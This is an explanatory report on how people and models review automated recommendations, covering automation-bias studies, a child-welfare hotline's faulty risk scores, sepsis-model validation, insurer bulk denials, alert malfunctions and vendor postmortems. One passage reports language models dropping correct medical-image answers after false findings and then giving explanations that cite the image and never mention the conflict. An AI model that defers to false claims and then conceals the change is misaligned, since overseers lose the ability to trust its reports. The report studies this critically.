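| Waiting for the recommendation | 30 seconds a case, or 3 hours 20 minutes for 400 cases | Probably a small loss | An online task |
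| Explanations | Reading time, which easier checking can repay | Can increase use of correct and wrong ones alike | Mazes and written clinical cases |
| Stated uncertainty | Very little | May reduce it | Online tasks |
| Easier correction | Saves time on each rejection | Reduces it | An online task |
| Accountability and bonuses | Longer checks, if they work | Unclear | Simulated flights and online tasks |
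| Training | 20 hours in the Pakistani trial | Unclear | Written cases |
| Planted errors | Up to 19 minutes a day in the example | Could reduce it | Airport security, and proposed for review experiments |

### Using another model as the reviewer

A second model can check every recommendation without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, and a person needs to review only the ones it flags. But its errors may not be independent of the first model's. Language models also give too much weight to input from other systems and people.

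In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automatic code-analysis program, some of which were false. When a note wrongly stated that a necessary safety check was present, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note wrongly stated that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. The models were less likely to investigate when told that a check was present, as people are when they see no alert.

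Instructions to be more careful did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and Gao had the model compare each note with the code in a separate request before making its main judgement. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring and did not lower it when they were true. A second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The method requires additional model calls, but no additional time from a human reviewer.

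The way a false claim reaches a model may also matter. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a small pilot in which four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After a model had answered, the researchers gave it a false finding. The highest-tier model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned one of 13 correct answers when the finding came from an image-analysis tool, and ten of the 13 when it came as a written statement attributed to a radiologist. The attribution may not explain the difference, because the statement appeared directly in the conversation, while the model had to request the tool's result.

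When the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one, their explanations almost never mentioned the conflict. The explanations often cited the image as the reason, and sometimes described it differently than before. A hospital that saved only the final explanations would have no sign that the answer had changed.

Everett and colleagues saw a similar effect when physicians answered first and pasted their answers into the system. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI went first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers, but it would be safer to withhold them until the model had finished its own analysis.

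Several models together can do better than one. Bokov and colleagues assigned models the roles of different medical specialists. The models first gave separate opinions and then agreed on a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the initial opinions on all five measures that applied to both. Another language model, which the researchers had calibrated against physicians' ratings, did the scoring. Bokov and colleagues also cite evidence that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view, and that discussion has less of an advantage over an alternative method given the same amount of computation. Models that all read the same faulty record can also agree on the same wrong answer.

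### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs some information that the fault has not affected. Yan's trainees could compare the advice with the classroom evidence, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants could see the walls of the maze. But at the lender, a reviewer who opens the customer's case may see the same false zero that the model received, and judging first would then lead her to the same mistake. To find the error, she needs another source, such as the original payment ledger or a phone call to the customer.

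A reviewer also needs enough time for each recommendation. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study spent more than ten minutes on each case, which would allow about 40 cases in a seven-hour day. A reviewer with 400 recommendations in the same day has about a minute for each. More time doesn't guarantee a real check, though. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

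Even with enough time, a reviewer has to be able to recognize a wrong answer. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study had the rules on the screen and still missed most of the errors that required understanding them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among the more advanced residents, although the experiment included only 20 residents.

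The experiments offer the least evidence about authority to disagree, because participants could usually reject a recommendation without asking anyone. But workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer values when they had to type in just one number. A nurse who has to call a senior doctor and write a justification before overriding a score faces a much larger obstacle, and might accept a recommendation she knows is wrong.

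## What staff did with recommendations in working systems

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, need a supervisor's approval to reject some of their software's recommendations. In 2016 and 2017, the software showed some of them wrong risk scores while appearing to work normally. An experimenter could not ethically have planted such errors, but the county was open about the fault, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could study how experienced staff treated wrong recommendations about real families.

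### A hotline with false zeros

People call the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, and a worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker hears the allegation and can look up hundreds of facts about the family in the county's records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. In August 2016, the county added a tool that condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20.

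For each child, one model estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts both estimates to the 20-point scale and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the call. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still turn it down if a supervisor agrees.

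The fault was in the live database queries, some of which wrongly returned 0 for counts and yes-or-no facts. A child with several earlier referrals could therefore appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right.

The researchers later recalculated the scores from the county's records, so they could compare the score the worker saw with the one the tool should have displayed. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation and calls without a score. This left 11,802 calls.

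Workers took some notice of the tool. The county continued to investigate about 45% of calls, probably because it did not have the staff to investigate more, but a larger share of the investigated calls had high recalculated scores.

| Calls | Share the county investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory by the recalculated score, before the tool | 58% |
| Mandatory by the recalculated score, after the tool | 71% |
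| All calls shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

The county investigated 57% of wrongly labelled calls, compared with 66% of all calls with the label. The gap between wrongly and correctly labelled calls is somewhat larger, because the 66% includes both. If workers had simply obeyed the label, the rates would have been the same. Workers treated the wrongly labelled calls differently even though every rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

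Staff did better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Among calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate the underestimated ones about twice as often as the others. The results suggest that this was usually right, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls they looked into in this band, and for 15% of the others. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except in the top band, so some families may have been investigated because of an inflated score.

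Workers may have corrected for wrong scores without suspecting them. A worker who listened to the caller, read the records and gave the score little weight would produce much the same figures. One sign of this is that, among calls where investigation should have been mandatory, the county investigated about the same share whatever score the worker saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low.

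That result is also hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. If high scores had caused the rise, calls with falsely low scores should not have shown it. Perhaps the tool made workers look more closely at the records in general. Or the recalculated scores may include things the county learned later, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator, so a call could have a higher recalculated score partly because the county had investigated it. The researchers think such updates affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

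### Why the workers coped, and what they did not find

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and suggested several reasons for them. The workers heard the call, which the model did not use. They could open the original records, where the family's history was still correct, and had time to read them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later might never acquire that skill, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, but the study has no comparison group of newer workers.

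All these explanations are tentative because the study is retrospective. The researchers could not take away the records or the earlier training to see whether performance fell. They also know the outcome only for calls the county investigated, so they can't count the children whom workers wrongly turned away.

The workers corrected individual cases but did not detect the fault. A worker who saw a long family history beside a score of 6 could reasonably assume that the model had weighed other facts, decide to investigate and take the next call, which protected that child but left the query broken. The tool showed only the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the screen had also listed the input values, because "earlier referrals: 0" would have contradicted the records. They also warn that workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the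 records, which would have made the false zeros more dangerous.

### Pre-ticked orders that doctors did not sign

An order pre-filled by the software should be harder to resist than a score. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined such orders in an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert uses fixed rules instead of a machine-learning model but reaches the doctor in the same way.

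During a year-long trial at 15 primary care clinics, the alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart. It contained a drug order and a blood test order, both already ticked. The doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it before continuing. If the doctor accepted it, the ticked orders went into a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them.

Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. They put the blood test in the basket after 28.2% of alerts and signed about a third of those orders, so the ticked box led directly to a test after about 9% of alerts. Of the orders in the basket for the two main types of drug, they signed 33% and 39% of those to start treatment, and 12% and 14% of those to change a dose.

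The design explains part of this, because doctors still had to accept and sign the ticked orders. The alert also came too early in the visit. One doctor commented that they had not yet met the patient. Others wrote that the patient had reacted badly to the drug before or that a specialist was managing the condition, which are good reasons to refuse. The most common reason was that the doctor would repeat the blood pressure measurement, which may have been a sensible plan or just a quick way to close the window.

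Many doctors seem to have dismissed the alert but followed its advice later, placing the order through the ordinary screens. A log of clicks in the alert would record them as having rejected the recommendation. In the trial, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw alerts received an order in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not. Blood pressure also fell more in the alert group.

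Doctors later cancelled eight drug orders and gave "error" as the reason. In four of those cases, the patient had told the doctor about the mistake. One patient had found losartan, a blood pressure drug they had never taken, on a visit summary, and the doctor replied that there had probably been a misunderstanding. Patients may have missed other mistakes, since they had to read their medication lists to notice them. The log would have recorded each of these orders as a success for the alert.

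### Looking for copied diagnoses in doctors' notes

People often worry that doctors will copy a language model's output into the record. Tao, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of this in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before seeing the specialist. The chatbot then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes in the group that used the chatbot without help from staff and 4.4 minutes in the group that had no chatbot.

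The researchers trained a classifier to tell notes written after a chatbot report from notes written without one. With a sample of 876 notes, it did no better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

The study provides only limited evidence about whether doctors adopted the chatbot's suggestions. The researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from copying it into the notes. A hospital that put the same text in the record, next to an "insert" button, might get a very different result. Doctors can also accept a diagnosis and type it in their own words. The more detailed comparison might not reveal this, because it compared only the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments each doctor recorded, and replacing one diagnosis with the chatbot's would leave that number unchanged.

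Other results suggest that the reports did influence the doctors. Of the 111 specialists, 63 rated the chatbot as useful for decisions and named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. The doctors' notes agreed with the reports on diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases and rarely contradicted them; in most of the rest, the doctor had left the diagnosis blank. But agreement doesn't prove influence, since the doctor and the chatbot could have reached the right answer independently. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to know what each doctor thought before reading the report, or what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

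### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicions

Doctors can also appear to have followed an alert that their own treatment triggered. In 2018, the health record supplier Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so if a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes an antibiotic, the score may rise and set off an alert. The record then shows both an alert and a treated patient.

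*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) summarises an evaluation that tried to remove this effect. The model identified high-risk patients in a reported 87% of cases, but in only 63% when the evaluation used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. The figure was 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

Outside evaluations of this first version were generally disappointing. At one large academic hospital, its AUROC was 0.63, and it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of hospital stays, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to past research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUROC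 varied between hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models, not only the one for sepsis, did worse in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the old one at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

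Most of the better model's alerts are still false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so a doctor with perfect judgement would dismiss the alert for the other 74% to 87%. The thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another site's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

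The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis during their first hour, before they had a blood count. Epic advises against using scores from that period. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so if the model caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all cases there. Staff who waited for an alert would have missed most of the remaining cases or found them later.

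Alerts may also have made the model look better than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a false alarm can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which is evidence against a large effect.

A silent trial avoids the problem because nobody sees the scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. Under the same general definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89, well within the range at the other four systems. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, the model flagged about 42,000 visits, 11% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when the researchers used only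 scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The new version may therefore still be less useful to a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

### Approving denials in bulk

A doctor may review sepsis alerts well and still dismiss most of them. An insurer's doctor who accepts nearly every recommendation may not be reviewing them at all. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the US health insurer Cigna. They described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. The system flags claims that don't match, and a company doctor signs the denials.

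According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, roughly 3,000 per working day. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time, and Alan Muney, who helped develop the system, said no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

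Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) later described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the company as saying that the process runs only after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim. Cigna also says that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". As ProPublica describes it, PxDx is closer to a lookup table than to a machine-learning model. This limits what we can learn from the case about AI, but has much less effect on what we can learn about review, because a doctor could sign off a model's output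 just as quickly.

The reporting suggests a financial reason for the speed. An ordinary medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay claims without checking them. PxDx made it cheap to deny them without checking too. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrong denials would cost it nothing. In the checking model, the insurer's loss is then too small to justify a review, although the patient still has to pay the bill. One man appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been justified.

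The dispute is still in court. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs asked in October 2026 to represent three million members.

A separate lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who have since died allege that UnitedHealth used the model to cut off care the patients' doctors considered necessary. They also allege that it has a 90% error rate. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the model, replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not decide coverage (CBS News, *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*).

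The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not an error rate for all denials. According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those appeals would show that fewer than two in every thousand denials were wrong. They would reveal almost nothing about the rest, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

A larger set of appeals has the same limitation, though less severe. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), published in June 2026 by the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests for nursing-facility care under private Medicare plans. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association of professionals in this kind of care, 19 companies denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies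 reversed 95% of those, so at least 17% of all denials were reversed on appeal. The inspector general did not test any algorithm, and people working without one might have made the same mistakes.

Employer incentives may influence whether staff follow a recommendation more than screen design does. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the model projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is accurate, their agreement with the model is very weak evidence that they thought it was right.

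### Why an override rate is not enough

Managers often have only one figure about human review, the share of recommendations that reviewers override. It is easy to calculate from the software's log, but very different kinds of review can produce the same number. If 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who override only those 100 have an override rate of 10%, and so do reviewers who override 100 correct recommendations and accept all the wrong ones.

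| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 10% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% |

The first two reviewers look identical in the log, although one catches eight times as many errors. If a silent failure raises the number of wrong recommendations to 300, and the careful reviewer still rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones, that reviewer's override rate rises to about 26%. The random reviewer's rate stays at 10%. A sudden rise can therefore be a useful warning, but a steady rate is reassuring only if the manager already knows that the reviewers are checking.

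How often staff should accept recommendations also depends on the system. A hospital that wanted doctors to accept half of all sepsis alerts would be asking them to treat many patients who did not have sepsis. If a model is wrong once in 500 cases and staff override it 20% of the time, nearly all the overrides are mistakes. The log may also misrecord the decision, as it did when doctors dismissed the kidney alert and then placed the recommended order elsewhere.

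Time per decision is most informative when it is very short. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low is strong evidence that most files went unread. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, because they may have been reading the wrong thing or answering the phone.

The Allegheny figures suggest that a real fault can have little effect on the override rate. Workers and their supervisors turned down 34% of the calls shown as mandatory. If they turned down correctly labelled calls at the same rate as all calls that should have been mandatory, that rate was about 29%. On that assumption, roughly a third of the mandatory labels were wrong, but the errors raised the override rate by only five percentage points. A supervisor could easily have attributed the increase to an unusual month of calls, and would have seen no increase at all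 if the fault was there from the first day.

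## Incident reports and outside tests of model APIs

When a fault hardly changes the override rate, people have to discover it some other way. Several hospitals and companies have described how they found such faults, what had gone wrong and how long the discovery took. The most detailed hospital reports concern alerts that use fixed rules instead of a machine-learning model. One such alert suggests a thyroid test when a patient has taken amiodarone, a heart drug that often affects the thyroid, for at least a year and has not been tested recently.

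### Hospital alerts that stopped or misfired

The amiodarone alert was faulty for more than three years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced this fault and three others at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own record software, and the researchers could read the source code and count every alert. They used the trend on normal days to estimate how many alerts should have appeared during each fault, then compared that estimate with the actual number.

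| Alert | What changed | Effect | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code went from 40 to 7099, but the rule kept the old code | About 9,800 alerts missing, 29% of those expected | November 2009 to February 2013 | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | About 177,000 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers, from old logs |
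| All reminders | A software upgrade tidied the code | About 859,000 extra alerts | A few days | Many users, immediately |
| Drugs such as aspirin for heart patients | After a server restarted, a drug classification service listed no drugs of this type | About 70,000 extra alerts | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

The amiodarone alert failed gradually. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients got the new code, but their alerts weren't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the number of alerts didn't change in the first year. After that, it fell as new patients replaced old ones. A researcher found the fault while demonstrating the software, because he knew that his test patients should have triggered the alert. The hospital fixed it the next day.

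The hospital had data all along showing that the lead alert had stopped abruptly. When the researchers graphed the daily counts of all 201 active alerts, this one stood out immediately. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status without specifying which values would satisfy them, so no child could meet them. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working, which may have made the gap harder to notice. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording it. Staff had logged no change to the rule since 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

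Extra alerts were much harder to overlook, and users complained at once about both faults that produced them. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. The aspirin fault still lasted 19 days because its cause was in a separate service that the alert software relied on.

These figures are counts of alerts rather than patients. The software can repeat an alert whenever someone opens the chart, so the number of children who missed a reminder was probably far below 177,000.

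Other hospitals also depend on users to find faults. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one alert malfunction. When asked how they found malfunctions, 24 mentioned user reports, nine mentioned ongoing testing and six mentioned reviewing reports on the alerts' performance. The sample was small and not representative. But if most hospitals learn of faults from users, and users mainly report alerts they don't want, missing alerts will often go unnoticed.

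### Eye drops and a change in masking rules

An alert can also fail when nobody at the hospital has changed it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults from several health systems that used commercial record software. Most arose because a rule identified a drug by its ingredient without accounting for whether it was swallowed, injected or put in the eyes.

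One hospital had an alert that suggested medication to help smokers quit, unless they were already taking some. The alert's list of these drugs included varenicline, which was then available only as a pill. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to the list, and smokers who were taking it for dry eyes stopped triggering the alert. A researcher thought to check the list after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

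Comments that staff typed when overriding alerts helped hospitals find three of the faults that caused unwanted alerts. One alert called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection. It also appeared for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, who don't need the tests, and one user wrote, "cyclosporine is eye drops!" The override rate alone would not have revealed this explanation. Comments can't reveal a missing alert, though, because doctors have nowhere to comment on an alert they don't see. At several organisations, an alert that recommended beta-blockers for heart patients failed to appear for people who used timolol, a beta-blocker, as eye drops for glaucoma.

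A sudden change in alerts may have a cause outside the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, from January to June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of these warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions, and it fired much more often in April. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software.

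The rise coincided with the end of Mayo's requirement that everyone wear masks. Most of the overrides came from one site, where many nurses were new and nurses felt that infection surveillance was not their job. Mayo had dashboards that showed how alerts performed, but they did not show why a trend changed. The panel of more than 30 experts who reviewed alerts did not know this one. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff.

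They sorted alerts by the number of overrides and studied those at the top. This method is better at finding unwanted alerts than missing ones, because an alert that had stopped appearing would never be at the top. At the Brigham, finding a missing alert required a graph of every alert.

### What carries over from rules to models

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns of malfunction across organisations and record systems. Alerts failed after changes to codes, after software upgrades and when staff moved them from one computing environment to another. Any of these can also change the features of a machine-learning model, because it reads the same records as the alerts.

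This kind of fault would often be harder to notice in a model. When the rule no longer recognised amiodarone, the alert disappeared for each patient with the new code. A model with amiodarone as one of 200 features would give those patients slightly different scores, and the total number of alerts might hardly change. The demonstration also exposed the fault because the researcher knew what the screen should show. Staff wouldn't know from memory that a test patient's readmission score should be 0.31, so a hospital would need to compare the new score with one saved before the change.

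How often rules fail is weak evidence of how often models fail. A hospital may have hundreds of rules, each of which someone can edit by hand, but only a few models. But models, unlike rules, can be retrained on outcomes that their own alerts have changed.

### Fifteen years of failures at Google

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) found that most outages in one of Google's oldest and largest machine-learning pipelines were not mainly about machine learning. They drew on almost 15 years of experience at Google and classified each outage by whether it concerned machine learning and whether it arose from spreading the work over many computers, known as a distributed system.

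McGlohon (2021) reports in *Demystifying ML in Production* that about 30% of the failures were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. These figures come from two separate classifications, so some outages may count towards both, and more than 30% may have had neither cause. McGlohon lists common causes such as new versions that engineers had not checked properly, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. The Brigham's software upgrade and its drug classification service would fit this list.

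Failures with ordinary causes can still have effects that ordinary monitoring misses. McGlohon describes how, when something breaks in a pipeline without safeguards, new models stop arriving or bad ones go live, predictions get worse, and users eventually lose trust. In a better-run pipeline, a developer notices the decline on a dashboard and steps in before many users are affected. But Google's Underwood (2021) warns in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first detected in public.

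The 30% could therefore be too low. It comes from postmortems, the reports that engineers write after incidents they know about. Engineers will usually notice a crashed server, but they may never notice, or report, that a model has become slightly worse at ranking. The figures also come from one company with very large pipelines. A hospital that buys a finished model and never retrains it would have a different mix of failures.

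### Three bugs behind one API

Organisations that rent a language model depend on the vendor to notice most faults in it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In AI services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to GPT models, engineers or customers reported 38.3% of incidents before any automatic monitor did, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI services' monitors also had a higher false-alarm rate (11.0% compared with 3.8%), and incidents in those services took about 70% longer to bring under control.

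Part of the difference may be temporary, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, which are poorly suited to judging answers. Faulty model output accounted for 14.5% of the serious incidents studied in detail and was often reported by users.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a vendor's account of three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and runs them on three types of chip.

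| Fault | Models affected | Dates | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix released on 4 September and complete on all platforms by 18 September | Worse answers, for some users repeatedly |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
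| The likeliest next word dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus) | A prompt that worked on one request could fail on the next |

The first bug initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed work among its servers sent many more requests there, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Some users were affected more than others, because once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up requests too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

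Engineers exposed the third bug when they fixed another one. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token was sometimes missing from the list, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between two steps of the calculation, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been masking a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether that fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

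### Why Anthropic's tests missed the damage

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran standard tests of ability and safety, checked some answers by hand and tried the change on a small group of users. It concluded that the tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live system, where a routing fault would also affect the test results.

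Even a test on the live system could have missed the early misrouting. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of a test's 1,000 questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server (both accuracy figures are invented). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 percentage points, while chance would typically move it by about 1.3 points. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points, which engineers might notice. A test that looked for individual strange answers could do better, and Anthropic has added one that looks for unexpected characters.

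Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Because the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the rise with the change they had made to the servers. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

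An organisation that had built Claude's output into its own software would have had even less evidence of a problem. A claims handler would notice a Thai greeting in the middle of a summary and might report it to the IT department. But a less accurate summary would look like any other, and the API would still report success.

### A worse product on an unchanged API

Seven months later, Anthropic received another run of complaints, but this time the API was working normally. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and a toolkit developers use to build their own agents.

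The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because the high setting sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium was only slightly worse on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and later made the setting more prominent, but most kept the new default. Complaints grew that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

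The second was a bug in a cost-saving measure. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user came back. From 26 March, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw repetition and odd decisions, and reached their usage limits faster than expected. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

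The third was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that Claude Code sends with each user's request. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

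The three faults would not have affected a customer that wrote its own prompts and called the API directly, but they might have affected one that had built an agent with Anthropic's toolkit. Customers can also make the same mistakes in their own software, and checking whether the vendor had changed the model would not reveal them.

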